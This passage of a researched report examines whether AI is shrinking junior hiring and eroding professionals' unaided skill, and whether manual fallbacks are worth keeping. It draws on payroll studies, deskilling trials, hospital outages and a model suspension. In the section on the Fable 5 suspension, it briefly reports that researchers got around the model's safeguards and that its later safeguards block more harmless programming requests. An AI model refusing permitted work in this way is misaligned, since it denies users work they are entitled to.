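Better teaching could also reduce the number of junior jobs. In Friebel and colleagues' model, faster learning is the only effect of AI that permanently lowers the ratio of juniors to seniors, because firms need fewer juniors to replace each senior who leaves. In one example, tripling the speed of learning reduces the number of juniors from 81 to 58 but raises the number of seniors from 11 to 23. A fall in entry-level hiring therefore does not by itself show that fallback competence is shrinking.

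### Radiology and the speed of change

Radiology is a useful test of forecasts about AI because enough time has passed to see that one prominent forecast was wrong. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reports that US residency programmes, in which doctors train as specialists, offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 per cent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over that time, so the real increase was much smaller.

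AI did improve at reading scans, and US regulators had approved more than 700 radiology tools by 2025. Mousa explains that the tools often perform worse in hospitals than in tests, and that insurers and regulators are reluctant to let them work alone. Radiologists also spend much of their time on other work, such as talking to patients and colleagues. When earlier technology made scans faster to read, doctors ordered more of them.

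If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, they would now have too few and would need years to train more. This supports the sceptics' view that people are too quick to write off a profession. But the shortage never occurred, so the case doesn't show that a market would have replaced the missing radiologists. The US government also pays for much of the cost of residency training, which doctors must complete before they can practise as specialists. A software company can stop hiring juniors without losing a subsidy or breaking a rule.

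Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a more general argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. AI may improve quickly, but firms still have to build products with it, learn to use them and reorganise their work. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and caution slow adoption further. They also expect many people to move into jobs that involve directing and checking AI.

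Slow adoption would make the hiring cycle much milder. In the simulation above, the number of juniors drops from 43 to 1 because the whole improvement arrives at once. If it came in four equal steps, one per period, the number of juniors would never fall below about 26.

Adoption data from 2026 only partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Organisations surveyed by Cognizant and the education company Pearson estimated that AI already did 33 per cent of entry-level tasks worldwide and 37 per cent in India, Business Today reports. That would be very fast for a technology that is supposed to take decades to spread, although these figures are employers' guesses and Cognizant sells AI services. But nearly two thirds of firms in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* expected AI to have no effect on their hiring. Firms seem to be giving tasks to AI faster than they are reorganising their staff, as Narayanan and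 Kapoor would expect. Professions in which beginners mostly do the tasks being given to AI may have much less time to adjust than the economy as a whole.

### When a skill is no longer worth keeping

Many skills have disappeared without lasting harm. Lifts used to have operators, and telephone companies employed people to connect calls by hand. Almost nobody can do these jobs now, and keeping people in practice would waste money. If AI becomes reliable enough, losing the ability to review contracts or write code unaided may do no more harm, and young people would do better to learn something else.

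This argument is sound if its condition holds, as Lovett accepts. But lift operators were easier to do without. When a lift breaks down, people notice at once and can take the stairs, whereas an AI system can misread a scan or a contract and keep running. The old skill becomes obsolete only when nobody needs it to catch such mistakes or to take over from the system. A second AI system could perhaps do both, if it did not make the same mistakes as the first.

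Employers can stop training people once AI can handle ordinary work, because that is when they start saving money. This may be years before AI can handle the unusual cases. Pay will rise if employers themselves run short of people for those cases, but they have little reason to pay for backup staff who mostly protect others. Another team was worth only $30,000 a year to each of the 100 agencies, however few teams were left, so a shortage would not lead any agency to offer more.

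Experts could instead charge very high fees during an emergency. If a system failed once every ten years, a team that cost $1 million a year would have to earn about $10 million from each failure and find a way to pay its members in between. A bank losing more than that might agree to pay. A benefits agency with a fixed budget might not be able to, even if its claimants were losing far more, and the claimants could not hire the team themselves.

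## Are fewer people learning the work, and are those who do it losing skill?

A profession can lose competence because fewer beginners enter it, or because the people already in it get worse at working without automation. The evidence on skill is much more limited. Researchers have counted beginners in records covering millions of workers, but have tested unaided skill only in small groups, mostly over hours or months.

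### Young workers on US payrolls

The most detailed count, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million people in the United States. It follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a large language model could do, and compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the top two groups with workers of the same age in the other three.

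Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15 per cent lower in July 2025. Almost half of the current gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that a fifth of the exposed jobs disappeared.

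Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the more exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent. Across all ages, employment grew by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 6 per cent in the whole sample, so the payroll data show no mass job losses from AI.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more young workers left. Separation rates, which cover both dismissals and resignations, fell at least as much for young workers in the most exposed occupations as for those in the least exposed. Beginners who already had a job could mostly go on learning, but those who would have followed them missed out, as Lovett's account of lost expertise would predict.

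The type of AI use also matters. Anthropic, an AI company, publishes estimates of how often people have its Claude model do a task for them and how often they use it to help them do the task. Where having Claude do the task was more common by one standard deviation, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. The effect shrank steadily with age. Where people mostly used AI for help, employment grew no more slowly for young workers and slightly faster for workers over 40.

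Starting salaries for young people show no clear relationship with exposure to AI, while those for older recruits rose modestly faster in exposed jobs. That would be consistent with the start of a shortage of experienced people, but the difference is small and the records leave out bonuses and shares.

### Interest rates and pandemic hiring

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a pattern but do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. Other changes in the same years could have produced a very similar pattern.

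A general hiring slowdown can look like the effect of a technology that replaces only young workers, because a drop in hiring reduces the number of young workers first. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and when borrowing costs more, firms put off expanding and hire fewer people. Suppose an occupation hires 25 people a year at age 22, so that it has 100 workers aged 22 to 25. If it hires 20 a year instead, it will have 80 workers in that age group four years later, but the number aged 35 to 40 will not change for 13 years.

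The slowdown would explain the whole pattern only if it were also worse in occupations exposed to AI. Economists at Google have blamed interest rates for the gap, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with estimates of how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates. Employment of young workers had grown by 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and adjusting for interest rates only reduced the difference to 17.8 points. The test is weaker than it looks, because the estimates come from rate changes before 2020 that mostly affected industries producing goods. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which is stronger evidence against the economists' explanation.

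The researchers have become less certain about when AI began to have an effect. ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026) reports that their February follow-up gave a range of 2022 to 2024. If the effect began in 2024, something else must have caused the first part of the decline.

General weakness in the job market has certainly played some part. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has risen over three years among young Americans both with and without a degree, although those without one are much less likely to do work exposed to AI. The institute concludes that AI is probably not driving the weakness. That is reasonable for young people as a whole, but it doesn't explain why exposed occupations have done worse than others.

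Firms may also have overhired during the pandemic and then cut back. In a version of the ADP sample that goes back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, and relative employment has since fallen by another 17 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a simple correction would have stopped once the gain was reversed.

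Their argument is good but not conclusive. A firm that hired too many juniors in 2021 has too many mid-level staff by 2024, and may hire fewer juniors until some of those staff leave. Friebel and colleagues' model produces such swings in hiring. But the gap hardly changes when the researchers exclude technology firms or computer occupations, where one would expect the most over-hiring. For the same reason, the cause is unlikely to be a 2022 tax change that stopped firms from deducting software development costs immediately.

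Education makes more difference to the result than any other factor they considered. When they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the 18-point difference shrank to 9, and in the sample that begins in 2021 it shrank from 19 to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. The pandemic may have damaged graduates' education, or demand for graduates may have weakened for some other reason. But AI is also best at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect. It isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

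ADP's clients are also unrepresentative of the economy, because they are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024 the difference between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the true difference could be zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, with differences of 23 and 21 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The 19 per cent figure is therefore a better guide to office work in large firms than to the prospects of all young Americans.

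The researchers also compared exposed and unexposed jobs within the same firm. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the update, says these estimates still point the same way but now depend more on how the researchers set up the calculation.

### Remote work

Working from home could also make firms less willing to hire beginners, who are harder to supervise remotely and learn less without colleagues nearby to answer questions. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) cites research showing that sitting near colleagues increases the feedback engineers receive by 18.3 per cent.

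Occupations that can be done from home are mostly the same ones that are exposed to AI, so the effects of remote work and AI on junior hiring are hard to separate. Suppose remote work cuts junior hiring by 10 per cent wherever people can work from home, and AI has no effect. Eight out of ten occupations exposed to AI can be done from home, but only two out of ten of the others can. Junior hiring will then fall by an average of 8 per cent in the exposed occupations and 2 per cent in the rest. A researcher who looked only at exposure to AI would find a gap of 6 percentage points and wrongly attribute it to AI.

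Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that the junior share of new hires fell to roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a large part of the decline when considered alone. When Lambert and Schindler considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often too small to distinguish from zero.

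They also found that firms that had advertised remote or hybrid work in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors than firms with a similar mix of occupations. They estimate that by 2025, about one in 20 financial analyst hires had shifted from a junior to a senior person, relative to hires of carpenters, who cannot work from home.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues get a different result from payroll data. Taking remote work into account reduces their 18-point difference only to about 15 or 17 points, depending on the measure. They also find slower growth in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller, filing clerk and receptionist. But few occupations are exposed to only AI or only remote work, so this evidence rests on a small and unusual group that may have been shrinking for other reasons. The studies also define juniors differently, with Lambert and Schindler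 using role and work history and the payroll study using age.

Timing gives some support to the view that remote work reduced junior hiring. The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the fall began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler cite an estimate that remote work explains 64 per cent of the rise in unemployment among young US graduates since 2019. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a New York Fed analysis that found AI did not explain the rise. However, remote work spread in 2020, which leaves a two-year delay to explain. The hiring boom of 2021 may have hidden the effect.

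Deming thinks the effects of remote work and AI are connected, because remote work split junior jobs into separate, written tasks that a machine could later handle. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note research suggesting that firms that went remote were more likely to adopt generative AI afterwards.

Beginners who aren't hired don't learn the work, whatever the reason, but the remedy depends on the cause. A tax on automation would do little for a beginner who isn't hired because the employer can't supervise her remotely. Lambert and Schindler are fairly optimistic, because managers can learn to train people remotely. They do not rule out large effects of AI, and their results cover only the hiring of juniors relative to seniors up to 2025.

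### Firms that adopted AI and firms that did not

Comparing firms avoids some of these problems, because two firms in the same industry face the same interest rates. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, there were 10,433 adopters, which made up 3.7 per cent of the firms but employed about 16 per cent of the workers.

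Junior employment at adopters and other firms followed the same trend from 2015 to 2022. From early 2023 it fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 per cent lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment showed no such break. The adopters hired fewer juniors, and their advertisements for junior posts stopped listing tasks that AI could do. Juniors already there left less often than before and were promoted slightly more often.

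A problem that affected a whole firm cannot explain the difference, because the juniors and seniors worked at the same firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found no sign that juniors at the adopting firms were unusually sensitive to interest rates. Remote work is harder to rule out, because it could reduce a firm's demand for juniors but not for seniors.

The decline also began before many firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If those expectations were too high, hiring could recover, but people who failed to find a first job in the meantime would still have lost years of practice.

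Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to government records of jobs, hours and pay up to December 2024. Workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI chatbots did not change their total hours of work by more than 2 per cent relative to other workplaces. They also did not hire fewer young people, even when they paid for chatbots and training.

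Early-career employment fell in several of these Danish occupations, as in the United States, but it fell just as much at workplaces that did not encourage AI. The early-career share of jobs dropped by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8 per cent. Even if every workplace that encouraged chatbots had experienced the largest decline consistent with the data, this would explain only about 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the drop.

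The Danish and American results may differ because they measure different kinds of adoption. About 43 per cent of the Danish workplaces encouraged chatbots, which may mean only that they told staff they could use them. The American adopters were a small minority of firms that recruited people specifically to change how the firm worked. It is plausible that the American kind of adoption replaces beginners and the Danish kind does not. The American method also misses firms whose staff use AI without such a recruit, which probably makes its estimate too small.

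Both comparisons would miss a hiring cut that all firms made together. If firms that had not adopted AI also stopped hiring because they expected to adopt it, they would look the same as the adopters. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as one possible reason for the Danish decline, along with the wider economy.

Encouragingly, people in their survey who used chatbots were also more likely to have moved into a new occupation since 2022, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. These moves were most common in IT support and office work and did not occur in licensed occupations such as teaching. Some people may therefore be using AI to enter work that once required long training. The records do not show how well they could do it without AI.

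### Doctors who work with AI

*Deskilling* is a decline in what a person can do unaided after relying on an automated aid. The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the video during the examination.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The doctors then performed some colonoscopies with AI and some without it. The researchers compared those done without AI to colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived.

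| Colonoscopies | Number | Patients in whom doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, doctors found adenomas in six fewer patients out of every 100 than they had before. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between about 1.6 and 10.5 per 100 patients. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the fall was not due to beginners failing to learn.

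But the study did not randomly assign centres to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, nearly three quarters more than in the first, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before without it. AI may have made up for only half of the skill they had lost, but the patients may also have been healthier.

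Three months is also a short time for an expert to forget how to recognise an adenoma. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the system to mark a spot and searched less actively when it was off. The harm to patients would be the same, but a bad habit might be quicker to correct than lost knowledge.

Ehsan and colleagues (2026) followed cancer specialists in their real jobs for a year, long enough to see changes that a short experiment would miss. According to Caosun and Aral, AI made the specialists more productive at first, while their own judgement gradually dulled, which Ehsan and colleagues call "intuition rust". The study had no randomly chosen comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the change AI caused. It also does not establish how many more mistakes the specialists would make if the AI failed.

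### Learning with AI

Randomised experiments can establish cause, but most of them study how people learn something new rather than how they lose an old skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library and let half of them use an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer most needs for checking AI's work.

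The AI group finished only slightly sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance. Caosun and Aral note that participants in that group who handed the coding over to the assistant learned least, while those who stayed mentally engaged did better. This comparison is weaker than the main one because participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more engaged ones might have learned more anyway.

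The experiment covers one short session and a quiz immediately afterward. It cannot show whether someone who starts her career with AI is a worse programmer after five years, since she may use the same library many times and learn what she missed. Caosun and Aral also cite a trial by Barcaui (2025), in which students who had studied with ChatGPT remembered significantly less after 45 days than those who had studied without it.

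The evidence shows that AI can prevent learning when it does the work for the learner, but not that it always prevents learning. The customer support staff kept some of their extra speed when their AI assistant broke down, and people wrote better cover letters after practising with AI. Lovett therefore goes too far in calling the difference between what people can do with AI and what they can do alone "empirically established" on the grounds that researchers find it wherever they test people without AI.

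People can also fail to use skills they still have, like the participants in Vicente and Matute's experiment who noticed an AI system's errors but followed its advice anyway. Caosun and Aral note that decades of research on aviation and medical monitoring have found the same behavior, and that neither experience nor training reliably prevents it. Only a test without AI would show whether someone who accepts wrong advice has lost skill or trusts the system too much.

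### When doctors and AI each give an opinion

People can change how they work with AI, and one trial suggests that the choice matters. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) gave 70 clinicians difficult diagnostic cases. The clinician and the AI assessed each case independently. The AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both opinions. In one version, clinicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and in the other they gave theirs first.

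Clinicians scored 85 per cent when the AI gave its answer first, 82 per cent when they gave theirs first, and 75 per cent when they used only conventional resources. The difference between the first two scores could be due to chance. This is encouraging for preserving skill, because a doctor who has to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer still practises making one, and the trial suggests this might be possible with little loss of accuracy.

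However, the trial did not test clinicians without AI afterwards, so it does not show that this way of working prevents deskilling. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, which was not significantly different from either version. A hospital that looked only at these scores would have little reason to keep the clinician involved. The clinician would have to add value on cases the AI handles badly or by taking over when it fails, and the trial tested neither.

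Other combinations of people and AI have done worse. Caosun and Aral cite an analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI made poorer decisions than the better of the two made alone, although they did better at creating content. Letting a doctor consult AI therefore doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis, and the way the two work together needs as much testing as the AI itself.

### What would measure a profession's competence

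None of these studies measures how much competence a profession has. A profession can recruit too few people for years before it runs short of experts. In the ADP sample, the most exposed fifth of occupations had more workers in June 2026 than in November 2022. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large fall in their number hardly affects the total.

A fall in test scores is not enough either. As a rough measure, a profession's fallback competence is the number of people available multiplied by the share who can do the work unaided. Suppose 1,000 people are available and 80 per cent would pass a test without AI, which gives 800. If hiring cuts reduce the number available to 900 but better training raises the pass rate to 90 per cent, the figure rises to 810. If all 1,000 stay but the pass rate drops to 60 per cent, it falls to 600 with no change in employment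 records.

Counting the people who learn and do the work is easier than measuring their skill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would record the age and occupation of everyone in employment at frequent intervals. Such data would show whether young people missing from large firms had found similar work at smaller ones. Researchers would also need to know which employers use AI, and how. ADP hides the identity of its clients, so the Stanford researchers could not match them to records of AI use. Danish data, which link a survey to national registers, come closest to meeting these needs. To test Ide's concern about mentors, researchers would also need a record of whom each beginner works under.

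Measuring the pass rate would require regularly testing a random sample of a profession's members without AI. To distinguish lost skill from skill never learned, researchers would need to test the same people repeatedly and compare each year's entrants after the same number of years in the job. Some test cases should include plausible AI mistakes. Employers could introduce AI at different times, in random order, so that those still waiting for it serve as a comparison group.

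Such tests would need about 3,400 unaided colonoscopies before the change and as many after it to have a four-in-five chance of revealing a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28 to 25 per cent. That is around four or five times the numbers in the Polish study. Withholding a useful system from thousands of patients to measure doctors' unaided skill would be hard to justify. Testing doctors on recorded examinations with known answers would avoid that problem, but it would show only whether they recognise an adenoma, not whether they can steer the instrument to find one.

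Good individual scores would not show whether a team could take over a failed system in time. That also depends on how many people are on duty and whether they can access the equipment and records they need, which only a full rehearsal would reveal.

Some of this evidence will become harder to collect. People who learned their profession before 2023 are the best available baseline for what training without generative AI produces. If a career lasts 30 years, about one in 30 of them retires each year, and many of the rest now use AI every day.

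## Will people be needed when automated systems fail, and can lost skill be rebuilt?

Even a precise measure of a profession's unaided skill would not show whether the skill is worth paying for. That depends on how often people will need it and how much harm it will prevent. A fallback is worth keeping when

yearly chance of needing it × loss it prevents > yearly upkeep

Suppose an agency's automated system has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year. A manual team costs $6 million a year and would prevent a loss of $500 million if the system failed. On average, the team saves $10 million a year, which is $4 million more than it costs. With the other figures unchanged, the team would be worth keeping if the risk of failure were above 1.2 per cent, or if the loss it prevented were above $300 million.

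This assumes the team can do the work when needed. If the team succeeded only half the time, it would save 5 a year, and the agency would be right to close it. But if the public and other agencies bore 300 of the 500 loss, the agency would count a saving of only 4 a year and would wrongly close even a reliable team.

### What a slow recovery adds

An agency can close a team it doesn't need the next day, but if it closes one it does need, it has to wait for a new one. If rebuilding costs 6 a year, the same as upkeep, then until the new team is ready the agency pays as much as it would have paid to keep the old one but has no protection, which leaves it worse off by 10 a year. Lengthening the rebuild from one year to ten raises the total loss from 10 to 100, and the chance that the system fails in the meantime from 2 to 18 per cent.

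The time it takes to rebuild a team can change whether the agency should close it. Suppose the agency thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the yearly risk is 2 per cent and a two-in-three chance that it is 0.5 per cent, and expects to find out which in five years. The average risk is 1 per cent, so closing the team seems to save 1 a year, or 5 over the five years. But there is a one-in-three chance that the agency will then want the team back. If rebuilding takes a year, this adds an average cost of 3.3, so closing the team is still the better choice. If rebuilding takes ten years, the added cost is 33, which is more than the 5 saved. The agency should close the team only if it could rebuild it in less than 18 months.

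The agency might also never rebuild the team. It would have to spend 6 a year for ten years before it got back a team worth 4 a year more than its upkeep. If it discounts the future by more than about 5 per cent a year, it would not think this worthwhile, even though it should never have closed the team.

In practice nobody knows the 2 per cent, and in Meng's model people underestimate the risk most after a long quiet period.

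### When hospital computers stop

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some factories and ports briefly closed. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on US hospitals by repeatedly checking whether their online services responded. Services stopped at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals they could observe. Of the 1,098 services that stopped, 239 directly affected patients, including systems for viewing health records and scans.

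CrowdStrike could not repair the computers over the internet, so people had to fix each one in person as well as work without them. Researchers timed the recovery of some hospitals by scanning internet addresses. Of these hospitals, 58 per cent were back within six hours, while 8 per cent took more than 48. A backup team that needed a day to start would have prevented little of the loss at most of them. The scans show which services stopped, but not how well staff coped or whether patients were harmed.

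Criminal attacks can last much longer. When an attack forces a hospital to work without its computers, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average and costs about $10 million, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. *A resilient workforce* describes the aftermath of a 2021 attack on Ireland's health service. Staff designed paper forms, radiologists went back to printing film, and services relied on personal phones and the post. Many staff had only ever worked with computers, so more experienced colleagues had to teach them to keep records on paper.

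Zhao and colleagues found the same problem among trainee surgeons at a trauma centre after a ransomware attack. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* reports that trainees who were good with digital systems struggled with manual ones, and senior surgeons had to work harder to teach them. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* found younger nurses complaining online that older colleagues, who returned to paper more easily, didn't understand their distress.

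These hospitals had a fallback partly because some of their staff had started work before the computers arrived. That experience cost nothing to maintain, but it will disappear as those people retire. The attacks took away only records, messages and equipment, and the doctors still knew how to diagnose and operate. Doctors in a hospital that had left diagnosis to AI for twenty years might be less able to diagnose patients themselves.

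### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

An AI service can also become unavailable without breaking down. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality immediately, so it suspended Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

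The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that less capable models could find the same software flaws. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, almost three weeks after the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the model's new safeguards block more harmless programming requests than before and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

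There is little sign that people took over Fable 5's work by hand. Customers could use Anthropic's older models or another company's instead. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so hardly anyone could have lost skill or dismissed staff because of it. In Reuters' *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision said they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models. Some of these models run on the customer's own servers, where the developer cannot switch them off. But Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* quotes a researcher who says many European firms still rely on large US suppliers for their scale and performance.

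Italy's data protection authority caused a slightly longer interruption when it blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky that found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' work. The study covered 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). During the block, experienced programmers became slightly slower at simple tasks such as debugging, while less experienced ones produced more and better work. Some of the programmers may never have used ChatGPT, and others could have got around the block. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so nobody had had long to forget how to work without it. A profession that had relied on AI for ten years might cope much less well.

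### Why many users fail together

The Fable 5 order affected every customer at once. In a failure like that, the 100 agencies could not lend each other teams. If each agency has its own system, with a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, an average of two fail each year, and the chance of more than ten failing in one year is below one in 100,000. If all 100 agencies depend on one supplier with the same 2 per cent risk, the average is still two failures a year, but all 100 fail together, about once every 50 years.

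Two AI suppliers can also share a weak point. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) notes that in November 2025 an outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, interrupted ChatGPT and other services. A business with two AI suppliers would have had no protection if both relied on Cloudflare.

Organisations may still have good reason to choose the same system. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) starts from the worry that a shared algorithm will fail everywhere at once, and proves that it can also do harm when it works normally. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can have its own staff rank them or use an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking if both use it. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate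 still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. A firm's own staff rank the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. Under a standard model of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the Mallows model, a firm's recruit is worth this much on average:

| | Other firm uses its own staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
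|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own staff | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, they average 61.8, less than the 62.1 they would get if both relied on their own staff. If the algorithm mistakenly ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires her, whereas a second, independent ranking would give her another chance. Independent judgement is therefore an externality in this model. When one firm uses its own staff instead of the algorithm, the other's average rises from 61.8 to 63.8, but the first firm gets none of that gain.

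Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, with this type of ranking error, there is always an algorithm that does such harm, no matter how accurate the firms' staff are. With other types of error, sharing an algorithm can be harmless or even helpful. The loss is about half a per cent in the table and about 4 per cent in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that firms choosing separately always achieve at least half of the best possible total value. This holds for any number of firms, provided no candidate has a negative value and each ranking is more likely to order two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Even as a worst case, that is reassuring about everyday use. Neither paper estimates the loss from an outage, which would be much larger if both firms had dismissed the staff who used to rank candidates.

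### Software and people as backups

A second AI system could be a cheaper fallback than a manual team. If the agency in the opening example had one, it would need the team only when both systems failed. If the second system failed in one in ten of the cases where the first did, the team would save 1 a year instead of 10 and would no longer be worth its cost of 6. The team would be worth keeping only if the second system failed in more than 60 per cent of those cases.

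Outages at separate suppliers probably overlap less than that, but AI models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. They did so more often if both were accurate, came from the same developer or had the same basic design. Accurate models may agree partly because some wrong answers are close to the right one, and better models are more likely to choose those. Even so, a second model is better protection against losing a supplier than against a plausible error.

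On some tasks, people make more mistakes than AI does. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians without AI scored 75 per cent and AI alone scored 90. A clinician who scores 75 is far better than nothing when the AI is unavailable, but when it is running, she improves on its results only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose AI is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and she corrects 5 of them but wrongly overrules it in 7 of the other 90. Patients would have been better off without her check. A hospital might therefore need doctors who can take over from AI even if it shouldn't have them check every result.

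Backup staff may also be unprepared. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals often prepare too little for working without computers, which makes medical errors more likely. *When all computers shut down*, which describes an attack on a general hospital, recommends keeping blank paper records in every department, training staff to use them and simulating an attack. Compulsory manual practice in aviation has the same purpose. Such preparation can turn a poor investment into a good one. In the opening example, a team that succeeds half the time saves 5 a year and costs 6. If the agency spent another 1 a year on rehearsals and this raised the success rate to 80 per cent, the team would save 8 and cost 7.

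### British submarines after a gap in orders

British submarine building gives some idea of how long it takes to recover a complex skill. Britain builds its nuclear submarines at a single yard in Barrow-in-Furness. As orders fell at the end of the Cold War, the yard's workforce shrank from about 14,500 in 1990 to fewer than 6,000 in 1995. The yard launched its last Vanguard-class submarine in 1998 and did not launch the first of the next class, HMS Astute, until 2007. The House of Commons Defence Committee found in 2009 that the Astute programme was 57 months late and £1.35 billion over budget, an overrun of 53 per cent. The builder, BAE Systems, had needed help from designers at the American submarine company Electric Boat.

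Lost skill was only part of the problem. In *Learning from Experience* (2011), John Schank and colleagues at the research organisation RAND also describe difficulties with new design software and report that the Ministry of Defence had given up much of the expertise it needed to supervise the builder. But if half of the extra cost came from the gap in work, that half would equal £75 million for each of the nine years between the launches. If the government could have kept enough designers and builders in practice for less than that, it would have saved money, even without counting the delay.

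One government placed all the orders, so employers relying on one another's training did not cause this loss. The government had a single owner's incentive to preserve the skill but still let it decline. The ministry later slowed the building of the Astute submarines, at extra cost, so that the yard would not run out of work before the next class.

### Cash in Sweden

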